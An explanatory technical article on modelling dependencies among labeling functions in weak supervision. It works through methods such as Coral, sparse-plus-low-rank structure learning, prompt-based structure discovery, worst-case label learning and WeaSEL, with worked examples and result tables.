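If labeling functions are programs, some dependencies are visible in the code. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2017) describes Coral, a system that looks for these dependencies without running the functions on any data. Users must write their functions in terms of a small set of named inputs, called primitives. For X-rays of bone tumors, the primitives include a tumor's area, its perimeter and the total brightness of the region.

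Coral first parses the code that computes the primitives into a syntax tree, which represents each calculation as a hierarchy of operations, and records which primitives are used to compute others. It then lists the primitives each labeling function depends on and links the functions that share one. In the paper's example, one function tests the area, another the perimeter, and a third a ratio computed from perimeter and brightness. Coral finds this calculation in the syntax tree and links the second function to the third, although no two of the functions take the same input.

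If five functions share a primitive, Coral links all five at once. Learning such a joint dependency from votes is hard, because the amount of data that Bach and colleagues' method needs grows exponentially with the number of functions involved. In a simulation with functions that were 75% accurate, the two methods did about equally well when the only dependency involved two functions, but Coral did better when it involved three or four. Coral still needs unlabeled data to estimate the functions' accuracies, but the amount grows only slightly faster than the number of functions.

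Varma and colleagues describe how inferring dependencies from code can produce errors in both directions. Two functions may share a primitive that has the same value on every example, in which case the shared input creates no dependency. Conversely, a tumor's area and perimeter rise and fall together, but separate code computes them, so Coral finds no link. To catch such cases, Coral can add a factor for the similarity of each pair of primitives and estimate its weight from data. On a mammogram task, each function used a single primitive of its own, so Coral found no dependencies from the code.

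The results also depend on the choice of primitives, which is difficult for text. If the only primitive is the text of a review, every keyword function shares it and Coral treats them all as dependent. If each keyword is its own primitive, the functions for "best" and "great" look unrelated, although their votes are strongly dependent.

Coral chooses dependencies without using the hidden label, so a cluster of strongly correlated functions cannot be mistaken for the label at that stage. The same error can occur when Coral estimates the functions' accuracies, because it still does this from unlabeled data. Its guarantee for that step assumes that the functions are accurate enough for the primitives to leave little doubt about the true label.

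### Separating the label from the links

Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, infer dependencies from the votes by analyzing all the functions at once. Their method starts from the inverse of a covariance matrix. For variables that follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in the inverse means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. Votes are discrete, so this holds only for some patterns of dependency. Stanford DAWN's plain-language account of the method, *Learning Dependency Structures in Weak Supervision*, describes the assumed pattern, in which functions form fully connected clusters, every function is connected to the label, and no cluster is connected directly to another.

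If the label were observable, one could compute the covariance matrix of the votes and the label, invert it, and read off the links from the nonzero entries. Call the part of that inverse that concerns only the functions *K*. Without the label, only the covariance matrix of the votes is available. Call it Σ, and let *a* be the unknown list of covariances between each function and the label, and *v* the variance of the label. The derivation has three steps:

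1. Removing the part of the votes' covariance that the label accounts for leaves Σ − *aa*ᵀ/*v*. *K* is the inverse of this matrix.
2. By a standard formula for inverting a matrix after such a subtraction, *K* = Σ⁻¹ + *c* Σ⁻¹*aa*ᵀΣ⁻¹, where *c* = 1/(*v* − *a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*a*) is a positive number.
3. Writing *z* for √*c* Σ⁻¹*a* and rearranging gives Σ⁻¹ = *K* − *zz*ᵀ.

The observable matrix Σ⁻¹ equals a sparse matrix minus a rank-one matrix. The nonzero off-diagonal entries of the sparse matrix are the links between labeling functions. The rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same list *z*, is the effect of the hidden label.

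For the four restaurant functions, with votes coded +1 and −1, the covariance of two functions is their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement. The covariances with the label are the rescaled accuracies 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The calculation gives *z* = (0.151, 0.151, 0.267, 1.245) and the following entries for each pair:

| Pair | Covariance | Entry in Σ⁻¹ | Entry in *K* | Entry in *zz*ᵀ |
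|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood and its variant | 0.80 | −2.185 | −2.162 | 0.023 |
| Either Mood function and Service | 0.16 | −0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Either Mood function and General | 0.32 | −0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Service and General | 0.32 | −0.332 | 0 | 0.332 |

Every pair of functions has a nonzero entry in Σ⁻¹, so reading the links directly from that matrix would connect all four. Removing the label's contribution leaves only the link between Mood and its variant.

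In practice *K* and *z* are unknown, so Varma and colleagues search for a sparse matrix *S* and a low-rank matrix *L* whose difference fits the data. They minimize

½ tr((*S* − *L*) Σ (*S* − *L*)) − tr(*S* − *L*) + λ(γ‖*S*‖₁ + ‖*L*‖∗)

subject to *S* − *L* being positive definite and *L* positive semidefinite. Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Σ is now the covariance matrix measured on the unlabeled examples. Without the penalty, the minimum is at *S* − *L* = Σ⁻¹. The penalty ‖*S*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *S*, which favors zeros. The penalty ‖*L*‖∗ is the sum of the eigenvalues of *L*, which favors low rank. The numbers λ and γ set the strength of the penalties. The problem is convex, so unlike the pseudolikelihood method, it has no inferior local solutions in which a search could get stuck. The estimated *S* never contains exact zeros, so the method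 still needs a threshold to decide which entries count as links.

### When two explanations fit the same votes

Splitting a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part can have more than one answer. A matrix with a single nonzero entry, for instance, is both sparse and of rank one. The split is unique if the sparse part is not concentrated in a few rows and the low-rank part is spread over many entries. Varma and colleagues show that this holds when the number of functions *n* satisfies

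*n* ≥ 40.96 *d*² × [(*c*max × *a*max) / (*c*min × *a*min)]²

where *d* is the largest number of links that any function has, *c*max and *c*min are the largest and smallest correlations between functions, and *a*max and *a*min are the largest and smallest covariances with the label. The four restaurant functions have *d* = 1, correlations from 0.16 to 0.80 and label covariances from 0.4 to 0.8, so the condition calls for 4,096 functions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer functions can be enough. Four, however, are too few. The votes in the example fit two different explanations:

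| | Actual situation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Mood and of its variant | 70% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of Service | 70% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy of General | 90% | 67.9% |
| Linked pair | Mood and its variant | Service and General |

In the rival explanation, Mood and its variant agree so often because both are nearly always right, and a dependency between Service and General accounts for the rest of the agreement between those two. Each explanation has one dependency, and both give the same probability to each of the 16 vote patterns. No amount of unlabeled data can therefore distinguish them, whether the method uses covariances or pseudolikelihoods.

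Adding a fifth function can lead a method that prefers sparse structures to either the right or the wrong explanation. If the fifth function is independent of the others given the label, the rival explanation needs at least three links and the actual situation still needs only one, so the method chooses correctly. But suppose the fifth function is another variant of Mood, which agrees with each of the first two on 90% of reviews. The actual situation now has three links, one for each pair of Mood functions, while the rival still has only one, between Service and General. The method now favors the rival, in which the hidden "label" is mostly whatever the Mood functions have in common.

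Varma and colleagues give a simpler pair of models that no amount of voting data can distinguish. In both models, two functions are linked to each other and the true label is connected to only one of them, the first function in one model and the second in the other. Varma and colleagues therefore assume that the label is connected to every function. This assumption rules out their pair of models but not the four-function example, where the label influences all the functions in both explanations.

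Their model also gives each link the same strength whatever the true label is, so it cannot represent a dependency like the one sarcasm creates, which links Service and General only on negative reviews.

### How much unlabeled data the split needs

When the split is unique, the remaining difficulty is estimating the covariances from a finite sample. Earlier methods based on the same decomposition needed a number of examples proportional to the number of functions. Varma and colleagues lower this requirement by using the effective rank of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The effective rank is 4 for four unrelated functions, 1 for four identical copies, and about 1.9 for the restaurant functions.

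The source block decay condition limits both the effective rank and the number of clusters, and it holds when the links within each cluster vary in strength. A constant τ between 0 and 1 sets how strict these limits are. The strong source block condition limits the effective rank to a constant times *d*, which happens when one tight cluster dominates the other functions. The table compares how the required number of examples grows, with *d* held fixed.

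| Method or condition | Growth in required examples | Increase from 100 to 200 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | *n* log *n* | 2.3 times |
| Earlier decomposition methods | *d*² *n* | 2 times |
| Source block decay, with τ = ½ | *d*² *n*^τ | 1.4 times |
| Strong source block | *d*² log *n* | 1.15 times |

The last rate matches the best possible rate for learning dependencies with true labels. Varma and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples any method needs. When links are weak, hiding the true label at most doubles that bound.

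These results provide little information about sets of labeling functions of ordinary size. With 200 functions and τ = ½, the formula for source block decay allows fewer than one cluster, so no such set can meet it. In simulations with 200 functions, when one cluster dominated, the 2019 method recovered the structure from fewer than 200 examples, and Bach and colleagues' method did much worse. Without a dominant cluster, neither method worked well with so few examples.

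The fastest rate applies when a dominant cluster makes the covariances easy to estimate, but such a cluster can also be mistaken for the label. The theorem avoids this mistake by separately requiring the conditions that make the split unique. A tight cluster makes those conditions harder to meet because it raises the ratio of the largest correlation to the smallest.

Varma and colleagues' tasks had between 3 and 33 functions, far fewer than the number in their uniqueness condition. Some of the structures their method found were plausible. Among 17 functions for classifying bone tumors, it found two clusters of three, one measuring the sharpness of the tumor's edge and the other its shape. It also found dependencies in the chemical-disease and film-plot tasks, where Coral found none.

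The covariances cannot establish some of the other structures. In the film-plot task, the method put four of the five functions into one cluster. Only their four covariances with the fifth function then remain as evidence about the label, too few to determine five accuracies. In a task of finding people in photographs, there were only three functions, and the method linked two of them. But three accuracies can usually explain three covariances without any links, so the link probably came more from the penalties and the threshold than from the votes. Using it still improved the end model's score, which suggests that a structure can be useful without being correct.

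### Functions written as prompts

Many newer labeling functions are questions to a language model. One function for detecting spam asks the model whether a comment tells the reader to do something, votes "spam" if the answer is yes, and abstains otherwise. These functions have no source code to analyze, and producing their votes means running a large model on every example. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Structure Discovery in Prompted Weak Supervision*, Su, Yu and colleagues proposed finding dependencies from the prompts themselves.

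When the labeling functions are prompts to a language model, one method feeds each prompt to the model, takes its vector from the model's last layer, and measures how similar the vectors are for every pair of prompts. It first removes redundant functions by finding the most similar pair, deleting whichever function comes later in the list, and repeating this a set number of times. It then assumes that the two least similar prompts are independent of each other and of all the other functions, and links the most similar remaining pairs until it reaches a set number of links.

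The two functions assumed to be independent make it possible to estimate accuracies. The label model is the three-function method of Fu and colleagues, which needs groups of three conditionally independent functions, and every other function can form such a group with these two.

The method chooses which functions to link without using votes or labels, so at that stage it cannot mistake a group of functions that vote alike for the true label. It relies instead on the assumption that prompts with similar wording make similar errors. Su and colleagues support this by comparing two heat maps for ten functions that label YouTube comments. One shows how similar each pair of prompts is, and the other shows how often each pair is wrong together. The maps overlap considerably, but ten functions on one dataset are weak evidence.

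Prompt wording can be a misleading guide to dependencies. In the Spouses task, two similar prompts vote in opposite directions: one asks whether two people are family members and votes against marriage, while the other asks whether they are married and votes for it. Differently worded prompts can also fail for the same reason, because they all go to the same language model. If the two functions assumed to be independent share errors, the accuracy estimates for all the others will be wrong too.

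*Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with the 2019 method of Varma and colleagues. For small sets of labeling functions, the new approach saves little time in finding links. The 2019 method took about 0.1 seconds on the 10 YouTube functions and 25 seconds on 73 functions for text-message spam. Fitting the label model took far longer once it included links. On the text messages, adding a single link raised the fitting time from under a second to about 28 minutes. When Su and colleagues doubled that set of functions by translating each prompt into another language and back, one link raised the fitting time from 5 seconds to about 32 hours.

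Deleting a redundant function avoids that drawback and also saves its language-model queries. Deleting 22 of the 73 text-message functions saved about 100,000 queries on the training data, and the end model did better than with the full set. However, although Su and colleagues' method finds candidate links without labels, they chose how many links to add and how many functions to delete by checking scores on labeled validation sets of 120 to 2,811 examples.

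More recent work again learns dependencies from votes, this time with language models as judges. Unlike earlier methods, the Ising models of Balasubramanian and colleagues let the dependencies between judges vary with the hidden label, so the amount of agreement among the judges can itself be evidence about the label.

This flexibility can also lead a model to misidentify the label. Judges tend to agree on easy items and split on hard ones, so a model that is free to define its hidden variable by the amount of agreement could sort items by difficulty instead of by label. The votes alone would not reveal the mistake.

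In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) extend the sparse and low-rank split to several hidden factors. By default, they treat the factor behind the strongest shared variation among judges as the true quality of an answer. When that may be wrong, they suggest either choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly or checking against a small set of human ratings.

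## Does modelling dependencies improve the end model?

Modelling dependencies improved end models by a few points on some tasks in the papers that introduced the methods for learning dependencies. It badly damaged end models on other tasks in a study that used true labels to pick the dependencies, even though true labels should have made the job easier.

### Gains of a few F1 points

Bach and colleagues compared the independence model with their learned structures on three extraction tasks, using hand-labeled test sets. The learned structures raised F1 by 2.6 points for disease tagging, 1.3 for chemical-disease relations and 0.6 for the polarity of electronic parts. They call the model they scored only "the classifier", but Varma and colleagues later listed the same chemical-disease figures as end-model scores, so the gains are almost certainly the end model's.

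Varma and colleagues state that the scores for their own method are the end model's. They trained a logistic regression on image features for the bone tumors, a recurrent neural network for the two text tasks, and the image classifier GoogLeNet to decide whether a photograph contains a person.

| Task | Functions | F1, independence model | F1, Bach and colleagues' method | F1, Varma and colleagues' method |
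|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease tagging | 233 | 66.3 | 68.9 | – |
| Chemical-disease | 33 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Device polarity | 12 | 88.1 | 88.7 | – |
| Bone tumors | 17 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Film plots | 5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

The 2019 method beat the independence model by 2.21 to 4.64 points, with the largest gain on the bone tumor task, where it had found two clusters of three labeling functions. On three of the four tasks, adding dependencies helped more than moving from majority vote to the independence model.

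Bach and colleagues noticed that their gains from modelling dependencies grew with the number of functions. The 2019 results do not show this pattern. The smallest gain came with 33 functions, and one of the largest came with three, from modelling a dependency that could hardly have been inferred from the votes.

Precision rose and recall fell on all three of Bach and colleagues' tasks. For disease tagging, precision went from 60.4% to 68.0% and recall from 73.3% to 69.8%. One would expect this if redundant functions had been pushing doubtful mentions past the cutoff for a positive. But F1 depends on where that cutoff is, so some of the F1 gain could come from a better cutoff rather than a better ranking of the mentions.

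### Losses from sensible-looking dependencies

Rühling Cachay and colleagues tested dependency modelling on two text tasks. In the first, 135 functions, each looking for a word or a pair of words, labeled 25,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In the second, 85 similar functions labeled 12,294 biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset as a professor's or a teacher's. The researchers deliberately included functions that should depend on each other in useful ways, such as one that looks for "not worth" and corrects another that looks for "worth".

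Their label model gives each labeling function an accuracy weight and adds five types of dependency between two functions, A and B. Each type is a factor whose value depends on the true label and is 0 in all cases not listed in the table.

| Type | Value +1 | Value −1 | Strongest IMDb pair (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | A wrong, B right | A abstains, B votes | worth, not worth | 238 |
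| Priority | A wrong, B right | A right, B wrong | original, bad | 327 |
| Negated | A wrong, B right | A right, B wrong, or both vote alike | worth, not worth | 219 |
| Reinforcing | Both right | A abstains, B votes | recommend, highly recommend | 226 |
| Bolstering | Both right | Both wrong, or opposite votes | best, great | 801 |

They used the last column to rank the candidates. For every pair and type, they added up the factor's value over the training set, using the true labels. They used the true training labels only for this ranking. They modelled the top *d* pairs of each type, with *d* from 1 to 40, and the label model learned the weights from the votes. They then trained a small neural network on the resulting labels and averaged its test score over 100 runs.

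Modelling the strongest one or three pairs of each type, 5 or 15 dependencies in all, raised the IMDb end model's ROC-AUC by less than half a point. With more than a handful of dependencies, the end model did worse than under independence, and it kept getting worse as more were added. The largest loss was 4 points on one task and 8 on the other. Even the weakest of the added dependencies, such as the one between "special" and "not special", make sense to a reader. Choosing the dependencies with Bach and colleagues' method instead also made the end model worse than modelling none.

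### How far apart can the two label models be?

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the choice of model can change a label. Let θ be the list of accuracy weights in the independence model, μ₁ the accuracy weights in the model with dependencies, and μ₂ the weights of the dependencies themselves. For any row of votes,

|difference between the two label probabilities| ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − θ‖₁ + ¼ ‖μ₂‖₁

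where ‖·‖₁ is again a sum of absolute values. The ½ term covers the effect of dependencies on the estimated accuracies. If modelling a link lowers the accuracy weights of two near-copies, the reduction counts here. The ¼ term covers the direct effect of the dependencies on the label, and it grows with their number and strength.

The constants come from the curve that turns a score into a probability, whose slope is at most ¼. Changing an accuracy weight by 1 moves the score by up to 2, so it moves the probability by up to ½.

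The bound's accuracy term can be very close to the actual change in probability. In the pleased-husband review, adding a copy of Mood raised the probability of a positive label from 38% to 59%. A function that is right 70% of the time has an accuracy weight of 0.42 on this scale. A correct model would split that weight between Mood and its copy, so the two weights differ from those of the independence model by 0.42 in total. The bound on the change in probability is then 0.212, and the actual change is 0.208.

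The constant in the dependency term is wrong for three types of factor. The proof assumes that each dependency factor is nonzero under only one of the two labels. That works for fixing and reinforcing factors, because any part that is the same under both labels cancels. But by the paper's own definitions, priority, negated and bolstering factors can be +1 under one label and −1 under the other, so their constant should be ½.

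They derive a similar bound for the end model:

extra expected loss ≤ γ + 2 ‖μ₁\* − θ‖₁ + ‖μ₂\*‖₁

Here γ is the error from training on a finite sample, and the stars mark the weights of the true model, which in this version contains dependencies that the independence model leaves out. The loss runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative once the dependency weights add up to 1, as they do with four dependencies of weight 0.25. The bound also can't be used to choose between the two models, because it limits the damage from using the wrong one in the same way whichever one is wrong.

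### Why one study lost where two gained

Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Their labeling functions may be close to conditionally independent, in which case modelling extra dependencies mostly adds error. Richer models may also need more data to fit.

Near-independence is more plausible than it first looks because of how they ranked the dependencies. Their total is high for pairs of functions that are often right together, and two accurate, common words will often be right together even if they are independent. Suppose "best" and "great" each appear in 30% of 12,500 positive reviews and 15% of 12,500 negative ones, and are independent given the label. They would both be right on about 1,125 reviews and both wrong on about 281, and the difference gives a total of 844. The real pair scored 801. So the top of the bolstering list may contain words that are common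 rather than dependent. "Worth" and "not worth" are dependent, because "not worth" can't vote unless "worth" does.

Bolstering and reinforcing factors can also work against the correction that dependent functions need. A positive weight on either makes agreement between two functions count for more than their two votes separately. If "best" and "great" often appear together just because enthusiastic reviewers use both, their agreement should count for less. The main experiment included no plain correlation factor, which could have accounted for the overlap without involving the label. The omission may have contributed to the losses, though the study doesn't isolate its effect.

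Bach and colleagues and Varma and colleagues modelled plain correlations. These have the same strength under both labels, so they cancel when the model computes a label's probability and affect that probability only through the estimated accuracies. All five dependency types in the unfavourable study can change the inferred label directly, and the model has to learn their weights without observing the true label.

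The difference also affects how much data is needed. In the general version of Bach and colleagues' theorem, the number of examples that guarantees the right structure grows with the number of possible dependencies involving either a given function or the true label. With 135 functions, there are 269 such dependencies if the model allows only plain correlations, and 9,180 if it has a label-dependent factor for each pair, because every pair's factor then involves the true label. The theorem is about finding dependencies, not weighting ones already chosen, so this is only a rough indication. But it suggests how 25,000 reviews could be too few for a model with label-dependent factors when 500 abstracts were enough for one with plain correlations.

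The number of labeling functions alone does not separate the gains from the losses. Gains came with anywhere from 3 to 233 functions, and losses with 85 and 135. The share of possible pairs linked doesn't separate them either. Bach and colleagues linked 1.2% in disease tagging, and the largest IMDb model linked at most 1.3%.

The tasks differ. The disease-tagging functions mostly drew on one ontology, so there was redundancy to remove, while the word-matching functions for reviews probably had less. Both sides report results on "IMDb", but Varma and colleagues used five functions to tell action films from romances, not to judge reviews. The measures differ as well. ROC-AUC ignores the cutoff, so it would not reflect a gain that came from moving it.

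On this evidence, plain correlations between functions that obviously overlap are worth modelling, but modelling label-dependent factors among a hundred keyword functions is risky. Both conclusions are uncertain because Rühling Cachay and colleagues report no run with plain correlations alone. Label-dependent terms can help in easier conditions. They improved the Ising models of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which covered six judges and so only 15 pairs. Those gains were in the accuracy of the combined votes, with no end model involved.

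### Guarding against any dependence

Another approach is to leave the dependencies unmodelled and look for labels that are reliable whatever those dependencies are. This requires some outside knowledge, usually a limit on how often each function errs.

Arachie and Huang (2018), in *Adversarial Label Learning*, give the example of identifying diabetic patients from obesity and high blood pressure. Doctors may know roughly how often each indicator misleads, but the two are correlated and may mislead on the same patients. Arachie and Huang's method takes each function's votes as probabilities, together with a bound *b* on its error rate. It then trains the end model against an imaginary opponent:

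1. The opponent picks the labels that make the end model's error as large as possible, while keeping every function's error within its bound.
2. The end model adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on those labels.
3. The two steps alternate until neither changes much.

If the bounds are correct, the true labels are among those the opponent could have picked. The end model's true error on the training data therefore can't exceed its error against the opponent.

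Arachie and Huang give an illustration with two examples and two functions. The first function gives the examples probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of being positive, and the second gives 0.6 and 0.1. Each has an error bound of 0.4. The best response is a probability of 0.18 for the first example and 0 for the second. Arachie and Huang then add two noisy copies of the second function. A simple average for the first example would rise from 0.45 to about 0.53, which would change its label. Their solution does not change, because each copy puts nearly the same limit on the opponent as the original function.

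The same reasoning works with ordinary votes. Suppose Service and General both vote on every review, and each is wrong on 20 in every 100. They agree on 90 and disagree on 10. Exactly one of them is wrong on each disagreement, which accounts for 10 of their 40 errors. The other 30 errors are shared, two to a review, so 15 of the 90 agreed labels are wrong. An agreed label is therefore right 83% of the time, compared with 94% under the independence model with the same accuracies. The calculation doesn't depend on why the functions agree, but it does require their true error rates, which may not be recoverable from unlabeled data alone.

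In practice the error rates are estimates. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* accounts for this uncertainty by considering all label distributions consistent with what is known about the functions, such as their error rates and how often they disagree. The method's predictions minimize the worst-case loss over these distributions. For any group of examples, it also gives the lowest and highest share of a label possible under them.

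With 100 labeled reviews, an estimated error rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points. Service and General might then each be wrong on 16 to 24 reviews in 100, so they would share between 11 and 19 errors, and an agreed label would be right between 79% and 88% of the time. That range is useful, but it is much wider for the reviews on which both vote positive. If these make up 45 of the 90 reviews on which the two functions agree, they could contain all 19 shared errors or none, and the range widens to between 58% and 100%. The paper notes that its intervals are not tight for small groups or when there are few functions.

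Avoiding the independence assumption also weakens the accuracy guarantee when the functions really are independent. Take three independent functions, each right on 80 reviews in 100. They are unanimous on 52 of the 100, and a unanimous label is right 98.5% of the time. Without assuming independence, we know only that each function makes 20 errors and dissents alone on 16 reviews. If each is wrong whenever it dissents alone, it has four errors left, and all three could make them on the same four unanimous reviews. We can then guarantee only that a unanimous label is right at least 92% of the time.

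The majority vote does better, with errors on at most 12 of the 100 reviews, compared with 10.4 on average under independence. In this example, a worst-case method therefore gives up little accuracy but much of the confidence in its labels, and the end model trains on that confidence.

### How well worst-case methods do

Arachie and Huang built their weak signals from one-feature classifiers and at first used the signals' true error rates as the error bounds. In later experiments they set every bound to 0.3 as an arbitrary guess. They report that the trained classifiers beat the weak signals even when the error estimates were wrong. The method handles only two classes, and *Stochastic Generalized Adversarial Label Learning* (2019) replaced its error-based objective to support more.

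The best evidence comes from *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources with Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues, 2021). Its method uses some labeled data to select small subsets of functions whose majority vote has a provably low error rate, without assuming anything about how the errors are related. In experiments on 45 image classification tasks, when the functions were inaccurate, the method was on average 15 percentage points more accurate than a version of Dawid-Skene that assumes independence. The comparison is fair because both methods used labeled data.

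*Adversarial Multiclass Learning under Weak Supervision with Performance Guarantees* (2021), a related paper by an overlapping team, extends worst-case training to several classes using a very small labeled set. The 2025 interval paper compares that method with its own and with several label models on eight datasets. The table gives the share of wrong labels on five of these datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Snorkel | Adversarial multiclass | Interval method |
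|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 29% | 30% | 31% | 29% |
| Yelp reviews | 32% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Text-message spam | 32% | 32% | 45% | 8% |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart recordings) | 35% | 40% | 3% | 3% |
| DomainNet images | 46% | 73% | 37% | 37% |

These numbers are for the combined labels, not for an end model trained on them. They overstate the benefit of worst-case reasoning because the two methods on the right each had 100 labeled examples for estimating error rates, while the others had none. The comparison did not include an independence model with the same 100 labels, so much of the gap may come from the labels. On the film reviews, the interval method did no better than a majority vote.

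The adversarial multiclass method did poorly on spam because it can't handle abstentions. The spam labeling functions almost always abstain, and the researchers replaced those abstentions with random labels.

### Training both models together

Another way to avoid specifying dependencies is to let the end model help decide which functions to trust. *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) proposes WeaSEL, which replaces the label model with a neural network. The network takes the review and the votes as input and gives each function a weight for that review. The weighted vote becomes a probabilistic label. The end model takes only the review as input. Each model trains on the other's predictions as if they were true, so both move toward labels that the votes support and the text can predict.

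On IMDb, with 12 labeling functions, Rühling Cachay and colleagues added a misleading function and duplicated it up to ten times. They took a function that votes positive on the word "excellent" and made it vote negative on every review where it would have abstained. WeaSEL's F1 score held up, while the scores of label models that assume independence dropped quickly.

A more extreme test on the professor and teacher biographies used one function that always gave the true label and up to 2,000 duplicates of another that voted at random. WeaSEL still matched an end model trained on the true labels, with a ROC-AUC of 0.967, while Snorkel and the three-function method scored about 0.5, the same as guessing.

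The end model makes this possible. Nothing in a biography predicts a coin flip, so the end model can't learn to agree with the random votes, however many copies there are. In another version of the test, the random functions were independent of one another, and three of them were enough to reduce the other label models to guessing. Those models' independence assumption was true in that test, but every pair of functions agreed about as often as chance would produce, so the votes held no evidence about which function was the good one. Text can supply that evidence. It would help less against functions that share a mistake on sarcastic reviews, because the end model can learn to predict that mistake.

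On ordinary benchmarks the gains over independence were smaller. The table gives the end model's F1 score, averaged over seven runs.

| Task | Functions | Majority vote | Snorkel | WeaSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses | 9 | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Professor or teacher | 99 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| IMDb reviews | 12 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| IMDb reviews | 136 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 175 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 86.6 |

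On the Amazon reviews, an end model trained on unweighted majority votes beat the one trained on Snorkel's labels by nearly 4 points. Weights estimated under a false assumption can be worse than equal weights. Overlap among the 175 functions may explain the gap, though the paper doesn't test that.

Variation between runs is also a reason for caution about the earlier gains. On Spouses, the standard deviation of Snorkel's score was 2.7 points, more than any of the three gains that Bach and colleagues reported, and they gave no spread. On the larger IMDb set it was only 0.2, so this caution applies to small text tasks, not all text tasks.

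WeaSEL can settle on useless solutions if it trains for too long, so Rühling Cachay and colleagues advise stopping early using a small labeled validation set. Many variants of WeaSEL that did well on the benchmarks failed the tests with random functions. The robustness tests also compared WeaSEL only with label models that assume independence, because the open-source version of Snorkel offered no way to declare the duplicates and the three-function methods did not converge when the researchers tried to include the dependencies.

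### What most users get

That last problem is common. Rühling Cachay and colleagues describe ignoring dependencies as the common approach in popular libraries, and it is still the default in Snorkel. They recommend starting with that approach, adding dependencies sparingly, and comparing label models on a small labeled validation set. This advice fits the evidence on both sides. Obvious duplicates are also worth deleting before fitting, since this takes no modelling and improved the end model in Su and colleagues' spam experiment.

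A small validation set can't reliably show which of two models is better when their accuracies are close. The WeaSEL experiments used 250 labeled validation examples for the film reviews and biographies. At 80% accuracy, a score measured on 250 examples has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Comparing two models on the same examples is somewhat more precise, but a set of that size will usually detect a loss of 8 points and usually miss a gain of 1.

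## Can unlabeled data reveal an error that the sources share?

Comparing sources reveals only the errors on which they differ. If every labeling function votes positive on sarcastic complaints, the label matrix is the same as it would be if those reviews were praise. No calculation on the matrix can distinguish the two cases, and collecting more unlabeled reviews doesn't help, because the new rows have the same ambiguity.

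The same is true of numerical scores. Suppose three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 9 points. If its true quality is 8, their errors are −1, 0 and +1. If its true quality is 5, their errors are +2, +3 and +4. We can work out only the differences between the judges' errors from the scores, and those are the same in both cases. Li and Cai (2026) prove more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every source's error leaves all the unlabeled evidence unchanged. They also show that the hidden shared part of the error can change which weights on the sources are best.

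### Two worlds with the same evidence

Li and Cai construct a small example in which this matters for a decision. Each input consists of three independent fair coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, recorded as +1 or −1. Two weak supervisors, which are imperfect models whose outputs serve as training labels, predict a number for each input:

- Supervisor 1 predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*.
- Supervisor 2 predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*.

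The true value is ½*u* + *v* in the first world and −½*u* − *v* in the second. A student model learns from one supervisor or from a weighted mixture of both. It can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns everything in its labels except the *v* term. The table gives mean squared errors.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
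| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Someone who has only supervisor 1 should use it directly in the first world and train a student on it in the second. But the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so any rule that makes this choice without labels is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

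If we don't know which world we are in, equal weights add little error. They give the student an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2 for the best weights and 3 for the weights that suit the other world. They also beat the better single supervisor. So the example proves that unlimited unlabeled data can leave a decision open, but it doesn't prove that the wrong decision always adds a lot of error.

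### Estimating accuracy from three functions

Sources seldom share every error. When only some pairs share errors, the other pairs still provide usable evidence. The three-function method of Fu and colleagues uses this evidence.

Code the votes and the true label *Y* as +1 or −1. A function's vote times *Y* is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average of this product is the function's rescaled accuracy *a*. For two functions *i* and *j*, multiplying the two products gives

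(voteᵢ × *Y*) × (voteⱼ × *Y*) = voteᵢ × voteⱼ

because *Y*² = 1. If the functions err independently, the average of the left side is *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. The average of the right side, *E*ᵢⱼ, is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. With a third function *k*, the other two accuracies cancel:

*a*ᵢ = √(*E*ᵢⱼ × *E*ᵢₖ / *E*ⱼₖ)

When the errors of Mood, Service and General are independent, the formula gives the right accuracies for all three. If sarcasm makes Service and General both wrong on 5.5% of reviews instead of 3%, without changing the overall accuracy of either, they agree on 71% of reviews instead of 66%, and their *E* rises from 0.32 to 0.42.

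| Function | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 70% | 67.5% |
| Service | 70% | 72.9% |
| General | 90% | 95.8% |

The estimates for Service and General rise, as they do for copies. Mood shares no mistakes with either, but its estimate falls because their inflated agreement is in the denominator of its formula. On the forty-minute-wait review, where Service and General both vote positive, the label model's confidence in the wrong label rises from 95% to 98%.

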